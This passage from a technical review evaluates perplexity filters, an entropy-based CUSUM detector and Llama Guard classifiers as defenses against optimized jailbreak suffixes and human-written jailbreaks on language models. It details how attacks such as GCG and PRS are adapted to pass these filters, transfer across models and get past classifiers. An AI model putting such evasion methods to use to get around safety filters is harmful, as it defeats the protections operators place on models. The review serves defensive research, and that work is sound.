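A weighted penalty keeps rewarding lower perplexity after the prompt has passed the filter. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) studied this problem, which they call perturbation waste, in attacks on image models that had to fool both a classifier and a detector. The attack makes an image look much more normal than the detector requires, but the image still fails to fool the classifier.

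Suppose three suffixes are available for the lentil soup request, and the filter's limit is a log-perplexity of 6 (a perplexity of about 400):

| Suffix | Attack loss | Log-perplexity | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 5.8 | yes |
| B | 1.6 | 3.0 | yes |
| C | 0.3 | 11.0 | no |

A search with a hard limit chooses A, the strongest attack that passes, but a search that minimizes a weighted sum never does. C has the lowest total when the fluency weight is below about 0.16, and B has the lowest when it is higher. At a weight of 0.16, for example, the totals are 2.13 for A, 2.08 for B and 2.06 for C. EPO's range of weights would therefore not help either.

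A fluency weight that suits the end of a search may be wrong at the beginning. A high weight may prevent the early changes that the attack needs, and a low one may lead the search into gibberish it cannot get out of. Bryniarski and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, no single weight works throughout the search.

One attack replaced the weighted sum with a rule that works on one goal at a time. The search works on fooling the classifier until the image does so, then works on evading the detector. This method and a variant of it defeated four image detectors. Against one of them, the attack success rate rose from the originally reported 2% to more than 99%, with the detector's false positive rate set at 5%.

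Rejecting failing prompts follows similar reasoning. It also applies the limit to the score the filter uses, unlike the averaged penalty in the 2023 test. Because the search rejects every prompt with a failing window, a very fluent stretch cannot make up for a bad one elsewhere.

But the success of the adapted attacks does not prove that the hard limit made the difference. The 2023 filters had much stricter thresholds, which flagged 6% to 9% of ordinary prompts on average, compared with 0.1% under the common limit. The strongest attack of 2024 also used a different search and a template. Boreiko and colleagues tried several ways of adapting GCG and found that simple rejection worked best, but they do not report results for the others. None of these papers compares a penalty with a hard limit using the same search, budget and threshold.

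A hard limit can stall the search if nearly every single-token change either fails the filter or raises the attack loss. This risk should grow as the limit gets stricter. The pair filter's loose threshold may let through awkward intermediate steps such as "Los York".

### Self-perplexity and the cost of the search

Boreiko and colleagues also adapted PRS to a windowed self-perplexity filter on Llama-2-7B. They again set the threshold so that 99.9% of ordinary text passes. The test covered the first 50 HarmBench requests.

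| Filter | PRS success rate | Median computation, relative to no filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1 |
| Token pairs | 62% | 1.5 |
| Self-perplexity, windowed | 62% | 6.8 |

Typical suffixes adapted to the pair filter had a Llama-2 perplexity of 56,000, so they would probably have exceeded the self-perplexity limit of 5,000. PRS found other suffixes that met the limit and worked equally often, but a limit of 5,000 still allows very unnatural text.

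All of these prompts also passed a self-perplexity filter on the whole prompt, with a threshold of 15,900. This is expected, since a prompt is unlikely to average above that threshold when every window scores below 5,000. An attack designed for the whole-prompt filter would be less constrained and might succeed more than 62% of the time.

Boreiko and colleagues argue that self-perplexity gives a false sense of security because it protects mainly by making attacks take more computation to find. The equal success rates support the claim about computation. The attack on the self-perplexity filter also had a tenth of the maximum number of steps, so a longer search might have found more jailbreaks.

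The evidence is limited because the sample is only 50 requests. A 62% success rate means 31 successes, with an uncertainty of about 13 points either way, so the two filters could differ noticeably in the protection they give. Both filters reduced attack success by 28 points against an attacker who knew how they worked. If that reduction is a real benefit of the pair filter, as the paper maintains, then the self-perplexity filter provides the same benefit.

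On a GPU that performs 10^14 useful operations per second, the median search takes about six minutes without a filter, nine minutes with the pair filter and 39 minutes with self-perplexity. The extra time would hardly stop someone who wants a single answer, but it would slow down someone who needs a new prompt for each of thousands of requests. It may also lead researchers to stop searching too early and report that a defense works, which is where the concern about false security is most convincing.

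A plain success rate doesn't measure how much extra effort a filter forces on an attacker. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a rate that counts each success for less as the number of attack steps grows. Under such a measure, a filter could improve the score even if every attack eventually succeeded. However, an attacker has to run the search only once. Boreiko and colleagues note that a list of finished jailbreaks shared online would count as requiring no computation, although developers are likely to block known prompts in newer models.

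### Stricter thresholds and other languages

With a threshold that admits only 95% of ordinary text, PRS had difficulty exceeding 25% success on Llama-2-7B, less than half the 62% it reached at the usual threshold. The stricter threshold also raises the false positive rate from 0.1% to about 5%. A service that receives a million short English prompts a day would wrongly flag about 50,000 of them instead of 1,000.

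The gain in protection may not carry over to other models. Boreiko and colleagues tested PRS and GCG prompts optimized on Llama-2-7B against six larger models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. Success rates stayed high on most of these models, even for prompts made under the stricter thresholds. A prompt that passes the filter but fails on Llama-2-7B can evidently still work on other models, and PRS's template may contribute to this. Boreiko and colleagues nonetheless suggest that providers could considerably improve safety by using perplexity filters, with little effect on users, a claim that their results on Llama-2-7B support much better than their transfer results do.

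Even the loose threshold would often reject requests from many users who don't write in English. Boreiko and colleagues translated their 300 HarmBench requests into 12 languages and measured how many the pair filter rejected. The requests are harmful but contain no adversarial suffix, so the rejection rates indicate how the filter would treat ordinary text in each language.

| Language | Rejected | Language | Rejected |
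|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 68.7% | German | 29.0% |
| Hungarian | 60.3% | Spanish | 26.3% |
| Polish | 52.3% | Turkish | 17.3% |
| Czech | 51.7% | Russian | 1.0% |
| French | 37.7% | Japanese | 0.3% |
| | | Korean | 0.0% |
| | | Chinese | 0.0% |

The filter rejected only 0.3% of the English originals, but more than a quarter of requests in Spanish and more than a third in French. Those rates would make it unusable in both languages, though the paper calls the rates for most of the grammatically simpler languages low.

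The paper relates the differences to how much each language inflects its words, and to the English-centered corpus and tokenizer. Inflection alone cannot explain why Russian fares so much better than Polish. The tokenizer may explain it, because Llama-2's vocabulary has few whole words in non-Latin scripts, so such text is split into very short pieces. Pairs of short pieces recur often, so they would have low perplexity even when the words don't fit together. The near-zero rates for Russian, Japanese, Korean and Chinese may therefore mean the filter hardly measures fluency in these languages. The paper does not test whether the filter would detect gibberish in them.

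## Perplexity filters and other detectors against fluent prompts

Boreiko and colleagues tested a filter against attackers who had adapted to it. Most tests from 2025 and 2026 instead use prompts that are already fluent, because either the search favored likely text or a person wrote them. Detection rates in these tests depend heavily on whether the detector scores the whole prompt, short parts of it, the model's uncertainty at each token, or the meaning of the text.

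### Filters against optimized suffixes

*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested five attacks on Llama-3-8B with and without a perplexity filter. Two of them, COLD-Attack and the paper's own DJA, have a fluency term. The three without one are GCG, its variant I-GCG, and AdvPrefix, which targets a different opening for the model's response.

| Attack | Fluency term | Success without filter | Success with filter |
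|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | no | 42% | 0% |
| I-GCG | no | 15% | 0% |
| AdvPrefix | no | 25% | 0% |
| COLD-Attack | yes | 35% | 26% |
| DJA | yes | 100% | 87% |

The filter stopped every attack that lacked a fluency term and had not been adapted to the filter, while COLD-Attack kept about three quarters of its successes. In the comparison by Boreiko and colleagues, GCG recovered most of its success once they adapted it.

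DJA's 87% is weaker evidence that a fluency term helps. Its suffixes on Llama-3 averaged about three tokens, compared with 20 for the other attacks, and a few ordinary words hardly change a prompt's perplexity. The judge's scores may also be biased toward DJA, because they are based on the same five qualities that DJA uses to choose its target answers.

Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, tested a filter that blocks a prompt if its perplexity, measured over the whole prompt, exceeds 1,000, the threshold Alon and Kamfonas used. Their attack builds suffixes from tokens to which the target model assigns high probability. They tried eight suffixes on each request, counted a success if any of them worked, and averaged the results over 13 models. The filter lowered the success rate of their suffixes from 76.9% to 76.0% and that of GCG suffixes from 64.7% to 1.0%.

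They also tested suffixes of random characters, whose success rate fell only from 54.4% to 52.7%. A typical random suffix had a perplexity of 871, which was below the threshold even before being averaged with the request's perplexity. A threshold chosen to catch GCG can therefore let through other kinds of gibberish.

Li and Liu suggest that a defender could do better by scoring only the suffix, but neither they nor the papers they cite tested this. Scoring only the suffix would probably help little against their most fluent suffixes. Typical examples had perplexities between 18 and 42 when scored alone, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also flag a lot of ordinary text. A few of their other suffixes, with perplexities of about 720 and 3,100, would be easier to detect. The defender would also have to know where the suffix starts.

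### Sliding windows

A windowed filter avoids the averaging problem even when the suffix's location is unknown. Jain and colleagues divided each prompt into consecutive blocks of ten tokens, so an improbable stretch could straddle two blocks and be averaged with more probable tokens in both. *LatentBreak* presents a filter that moves a ten-token window along the prompt one token at a time and uses the highest perplexity it finds. If the improbable stretch is at least ten tokens long, at least one window falls entirely within it.

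This filter detected most suffix attacks. It also detected attacks that use long templates, such as AutoDAN-HGA, because the templates still contain local peaks in perplexity. *LatentBreak* introduces an attack that replaces words in the request with near-synonyms instead of adding a suffix or template. The resulting prompts were about as hard for the filter to detect as the original requests.

Only three of 600 harmless prompts (0.5%) exceeded the threshold. That is too few to estimate the false positive rate precisely, and the rate on other ordinary prompts could well be above 1%.

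### Jailbreaks written by people

In an August 2026 audit, *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy tested a windowed filter on 100 publicly shared jailbreak prompts, including role-play and hypothetical scenarios, from more than 40 sources. They ran the prompts on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and tried five filter thresholds, which gave 3,000 records. The filter flagged none of them, although 346 were successful jailbreaks.

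The test was smaller than the number of records suggests. A prompt that stays below the lowest threshold also stays below the other four, so the result amounts to 100 prompts passing the strictest setting. The 346 successes, divided by five, correspond to about 69 combinations of prompt and model.

The result also follows partly from the definition of the prompts. Pratap and colleagues call a jailbreak "semantic" only if its perplexity is in the range of ordinary text, so a filter that looks for unusual perplexity could hardly detect one. Such prompts still work on some recent models. In the audit, Granite 4.1 complied with 56 of the 100 without a defense, and Phi-4 with 24. The other four models refused them all, so an operator would have gained far more from choosing one of those models than from adding the filter.

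In their audit, Pratap and colleagues write that a "token-ratio heuristic" filtered 803 records without any signal above the threshold, but they do not explain how this fits with zero detections. They also conclude that no threshold could work without rejecting most ordinary prompts, though they did not measure how many ordinary prompts the filter would flag. Their main finding is still plausible, because Alon and Kamfonas's classifier caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks it was tested on.

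### An entropy detector

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look for a different sign of an adversarial suffix. Their detector, presented at ICML 2026, measures how uncertain the target model is before each token of the user's message. The measure is the entropy of the model's predictions:

entropy = −Σ p(token) × log p(token), summed over the whole vocabulary

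Perplexity depends on the probability of the token that actually comes next, whereas entropy depends only on how widely the model spreads its predictions. Entropy is high after "soup with", where many words would fit, and low after "step by". If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39 nats. If one token has a probability of 95% and another has 5%, it is 0.20 nats.

High next-token entropy could expose a fluent attack because a search such as AutoDAN's works best where many tokens are plausible. Alshaalan and Rodrigues found that entropy often rises at the start of an optimized suffix and stays high, even when the perplexity of the whole prompt is unremarkable. Requests without a suffix, including harmful ones, had entropies similar to those of the system prompt.

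The detector works in three steps:

1. It computes the entropy at every token of the system prompt. The median becomes the baseline. The median distance from the baseline, multiplied by 1.4826, becomes the scale. (For normally distributed data, this scale equals the standard deviation.) Medians keep a few extreme tokens from distorting either value.
2. It standardizes the entropy at each token of the user's message: z = (entropy − baseline) / scale.
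3. It adds the z values in a running sum that cannot fall below zero, and raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold h.

The rule for the running sum is:

new sum = max(0, old sum + z − k)

A positive value of the constant k makes the detector less sensitive, and the main tests set k to zero. The detector uses the CUSUM (cumulative sum) method, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for detecting a lasting change in a series of measurements.

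Suppose the entropies in a short system prompt are 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 4.0. The baseline is 2.0, and the distances from it are 1.0, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 2.0. Their median is 0.5, so the scale is 0.74. The user's message has four ordinary tokens followed by a suffix, and h is 5.

| Token | Entropy | z | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.37 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.26 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.48 | 2 | 2 |
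| 4 | 0.52 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 (suffix starts) | 2.74 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2.74 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 2.74 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | 2.74 | 1 | 4 |
| 9 | 2.74 | 1 | 5: alarm |

The third token has the highest entropy in the message, but the sum returns to zero right after it. Each suffix token is less unusual, but together they trigger the alarm because they all lie above the baseline. The detector takes the token after the last zero as the start of the suffix, which is correct in this example.

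The target model computes these probabilities anyway, so the detector adds very little work. It needs access to the probabilities, which a company has for its own model but a customer of a closed service may not. Alshaalan and Rodrigues describe the method as training-free because it requires no additional model, but they used labeled attacks and ordinary prompts to choose h.

### The perplexity-matched benchmark

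Alshaalan and Rodrigues built a set of 1,012 attacks and 1,012 ordinary prompts for each of six models to test the detector where perplexity cannot help. The attacks came from GCG, AutoDAN, AdvPrompter, BEAST and AutoDAN-HGA. The ordinary prompts were questions in several languages and general instructions, chosen to match the perplexity distribution of the AutoDAN, AdvPrompter and BEAST prompts.

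They report two measures. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt, so guessing gives 0.5. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For windowed perplexity, the table shows the window length with the best F1 on each model.

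| Model | Whole-prompt perplexity, AUROC | Windowed perplexity, F1 / AUROC | Entropy detector, F1 / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.46 | 0.74 / 0.77 | 0.82 / 0.88 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.74 / 0.78 | 0.80 / 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.50 | 0.77 / 0.85 | 0.77 / 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.51 | 0.77 / 0.84 | 0.80 / 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51 | 0.83 / 0.91 | 0.85 / 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.50 | 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.91 |

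The way the set was built forced whole-prompt perplexity to score about 0.5. Its F1 was 0.67 on every model, which is what a filter would get by flagging everything in a set that is half attacks. The entropy detector was clearly better than windowed perplexity on the Llama-2 models. On Vicuna-7B it was no better, and on Vicuna-13B its lead of 0.03 was much smaller than the variation between test runs.

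A further experiment on Llama-2-7B separated the effect of entropy from that of the running sum. It compared entropy with each token's negative log-probability, the quantity that perplexity averages.

| Method | F1 with negative log-probability | F1 with entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest value at any single token | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Running sum | 0.87 | 0.82 |

The running sum made the larger difference, and it worked better with negative log-probability than with entropy. Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept entropy because the system prompt provides a natural baseline for it. The fluent attacks in this benchmark evidently caused small deviations in the same token probabilities that a perplexity filter uses. Adding up these deviations made them detectable, whereas averaging over the prompt hid them.

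Two features of the comparison may exaggerate the advantage. The windowed filter used consecutive blocks, which can split an improbable stretch of text, whereas a sliding window would avoid this. The ordinary prompts also matched the attacks in perplexity but not in length. A running sum has more opportunities to reach its threshold in a long prompt, and a suffix makes a prompt longer. Alon and Kamfonas had already found that length helped to identify GCG prompts, so some of the improvement may come from length.

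### Locating the suffix

On Llama-2-7B, every alarm that the entropy detector raised on an attack fell inside the suffix. Alshaalan and Rodrigues report 79.6% because they count all flagged prompts, and the other 20.4% were ordinary prompts with no suffix. For windowed perplexity, only 17% to 46% of flagged prompts were attacks with alarms solely inside the suffix. Many other alarms came from blocks that covered the end of the request and the start of the suffix, partly because the method uses blocks.

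If a detector located the suffix accurately, a service could remove it, or score it separately as Li and Liu suggest. The published results show whether an alarm fell inside the suffix, but not how close the estimated start was to the true one. They also imply a high error rate, since a precision of 79.6% and an F1 of 0.82 mean that the detector caught about 85% of attacks and flagged about 22% of ordinary prompts.

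### Unseen and adaptive attacks

In the main test, the detector's threshold was set using examples of all five attacks. Alshaalan and Rodrigues also set the threshold without examples of one attack, then tested the detector on that attack. Its average F1 fell to between 0.45 and 0.49, slightly below windowed perplexity's 0.47 to 0.51. With k at −0.5, which makes the detector more sensitive, its average F1 was 0.49 to 0.53, slightly above windowed perplexity's.

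Much of the fall in F1 from about 0.8 probably comes from the mix of prompts. Each of these tests combined the ordinary prompts with 100 to 312 prompts from a single kind of attack. At its earlier error rates, the detector would catch 85% of 200 attacks and flag 22% of 1,012 ordinary prompts, which gives an F1 of 0.57. AUROC, which does not depend on the mix, stayed at 0.87 to 0.90 for the more sensitive setting. The detector can therefore still rank unseen attacks above most ordinary prompts, but so can windowed perplexity, with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.89.

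Alshaalan and Rodrigues did not test an adaptive attack on their detector, though they acknowledge that attackers may try one. Some of the GCG suffixes in the benchmark had been optimized to evade a safety classifier, but none to keep entropy low. Anyone with the target model's parameters can compute the running sum and reject candidates that exceed the threshold, as in the adapted attacks of Boreiko and colleagues. Until someone tests such an attack, the AUROC of 0.88 applies only to attackers who do not know about the detector or ignore it.

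### Why a small false positive rate can still be too high

Benchmarks often contain as many attacks as ordinary prompts, but attacks are probably rare on a real service. Suppose a service receives 1 million prompts and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, are attacks. A filter with a false positive rate of 10% flags 99,900 of the 999,000 ordinary prompts and at most 1,000 attacks. At one minute per flagged prompt, a person would need about 1,700 hours to check them all.

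The table compares this filter with two others on the same million prompts. The rates for the entropy detector come from a supplementary test by Alshaalan and Rodrigues. Its false positive rate in that test ranged from 18% to 29%, depending on which ordinary prompts they used, and the table uses 18%.

| Detector | Ordinary prompts flagged | Attacks flagged | Share of flagged prompts that are attacks |
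|---|---|---|---|
| 10% false positives, catches every attack | 99,900 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Entropy detector, 18% false positives, catches 84% | 179,820 | 840 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% false positives, catches every attack | 999 | 1,000 | 50% |

Even a perfect detection rate hardly helps in the first row, because ordinary prompts outnumber attacks by 999 to 1. The entropy detector's precision was about 80% on the balanced benchmark but would be less than 1% in this example. A service could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but it would then miss more attacks.

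Choosing the threshold with the best F1 on a balanced set can produce an unusable filter. In the same supplementary test, the hardest ordinary prompts had higher perplexities than most of the attacks, and the windowed-perplexity threshold with the best F1 flagged 99% of the ordinary prompts.

How many ordinary prompts a filter can acceptably flag depends on what the service does with them. If rejecting one ordinary prompt in ten is unacceptable, the service may still be able to send that many to a second, more accurate check.

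### Classifiers that judge meaning

The second check could be a content classifier, a model that classifies whether a prompt or an answer violates a written policy. Llama Guard, a widely used open classifier from Meta, is a fine-tuned language model. It classifies text by what it is about, so fluency alone should do little to help a suffix get past it.

Li and Liu tested this by applying Llama Guard 3 to the target models' answers. The table shows average success rates over 13 models, with eight suffixes per request.

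| Defense | Random suffixes | GCG suffixes | Logit-gap suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 64.7% | 76.9% |
| Perplexity filter | 52.7% | 1.0% | 76.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.1% | 8.5% | 17.5% |
| Both | at most 6.1% | at most 1.0% | 16.6% to 17.5% |

Llama Guard 3 blocked between 52% and 56% of answers for each of the three kinds of suffix. It was far more effective than the perplexity filter against fluent suffixes. Adding the perplexity filter stopped most of the remaining GCG attacks but made almost no difference to the fluent ones.

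The fluent suffixes did much worse than average on Qwen2.5-72B, one of the largest targets. They succeeded on 37.9% of requests without a defense and on 30.4% with Llama Guard 3.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested two earlier versions on prompts instead of answers, using a stream of 724 attacks and 16,573 ordinary prompts. Llama Guard 1 caught 85% of the attacks with a precision of 77%, and Llama Guard 2 caught 67% with a precision of 81%. These figures imply false positive rates of about 1.1% and 0.7%. In the example with 1 million prompts, Llama Guard 1 would flag about 11,000 ordinary prompts and 850 attacks. About 7% of its flags would be correct, which is still low but much higher than for the entropy detector.

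An attacker can also target the classifier. GCG suffixes optimized against Llama Guard lowered the share of attacks it caught. Each check adds about half a second to the target model's own running time on a high-end GPU.

The audit by Pratap and colleagues gives indirect evidence about content classifiers because it used Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The perplexity filter missed 346 jailbreaks, which counted as successes because Llama Guard 3 had labeled the answers as harmful compliance. The same classifier, with the same instructions, could therefore have blocked those answers. But this does not show how reliable the classifier is, since any harmful answer it missed would not be among the 346.

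Judging meaning is harder when the harmful purpose only emerges over several messages. Pratap and colleagues also tested a monitor that scored each turn of a four-turn conversation for harmfulness and added up the scores with the CUSUM rule. It flagged 12.1% of the 2,526 conversations that ended in a jailbreak and 15.1% of the others. The individual messages looked innocuous, so their scores added up to little. Half of the scores came from a keyword search and half from a language model. The paper reports only combined results, so the language model may have done better than these figures suggest.

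### A filter as the trigger for a classifier

A service can save computation by running a lightweight detector on every prompt and calling the classifier only when the detector's score is high enough. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried this on their stream of 17,297 prompts. At the threshold with the best F1, the entropy detector reduced calls by 22.3% for Llama Guard 1 and 16.7% for Llama Guard 2.

Thresholds with almost the same F1 saved more calls, 42.2% for Llama Guard 1 and 33.8% for Llama Guard 2, but the share of attacks caught fell from 85% to 82% for Llama Guard 1 and from 67% to 65% for Llama Guard 2. The 42.2% saving is 7,301 calls, or a little over an hour of GPU time. Under the same rule, windowed perplexity saved 18.2% and 13.5%, and whole-prompt perplexity saved almost nothing. The stream put perplexity at a disadvantage because its ordinary prompts had been selected to have higher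 perplexities than the attacks.

This arrangement catches fewer attacks than the classifier alone. Suppose a detector catches 84% of attacks and flags 18% of ordinary prompts, a classifier catches 85% and flags 1.1%, and their errors are independent. If both must flag a prompt, the system catches 71% of attacks and flags 0.2% of ordinary prompts. If either is enough, it catches 98% of attacks but flags 19% of ordinary prompts. A detector used as a trigger therefore needs a low threshold so that few attacks escape before reaching the classifier, which limits how many classifier calls it can save.

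Human-written jailbreaks are a bigger problem for a detector used to trigger a classifier. The perplexity filter in the audit by Pratap and colleagues would not have sent any of the 346 successful jailbreaks to the classifier. The entropy detector might do better, but Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested it only on optimized suffixes and limit their claims to those attacks. A service that uses either detector as a trigger would need another way to catch jailbreaks that have no suffix, such as running the classifier on the model's answers.

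### The cost to attackers

A filter can also be worthwhile if it forces attackers to do more computation, as it did when Boreiko and colleagues adapted PRS. It adds much less computation to a search that already favors likely tokens. Li and Liu found eight suffixes for a family of models in about two minutes on one GPU, whereas a single GCG search took more than five hours. They searched on models with at most about 2 billion parameters, and the suffixes also worked on models of the same family with up to 72 billion. A whole-prompt filter hardly affected these suffixes, so it added almost no work for the attacker.

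The results on a closed model were much weaker. Suffixes transferred to Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 5.4% of requests, compared with 4.0% for a simple affirmative phrase, and the difference was not statistically significant. The low cost therefore applies to open models and their close relatives. An attacker who uses a published jailbreak does not need to run a search.
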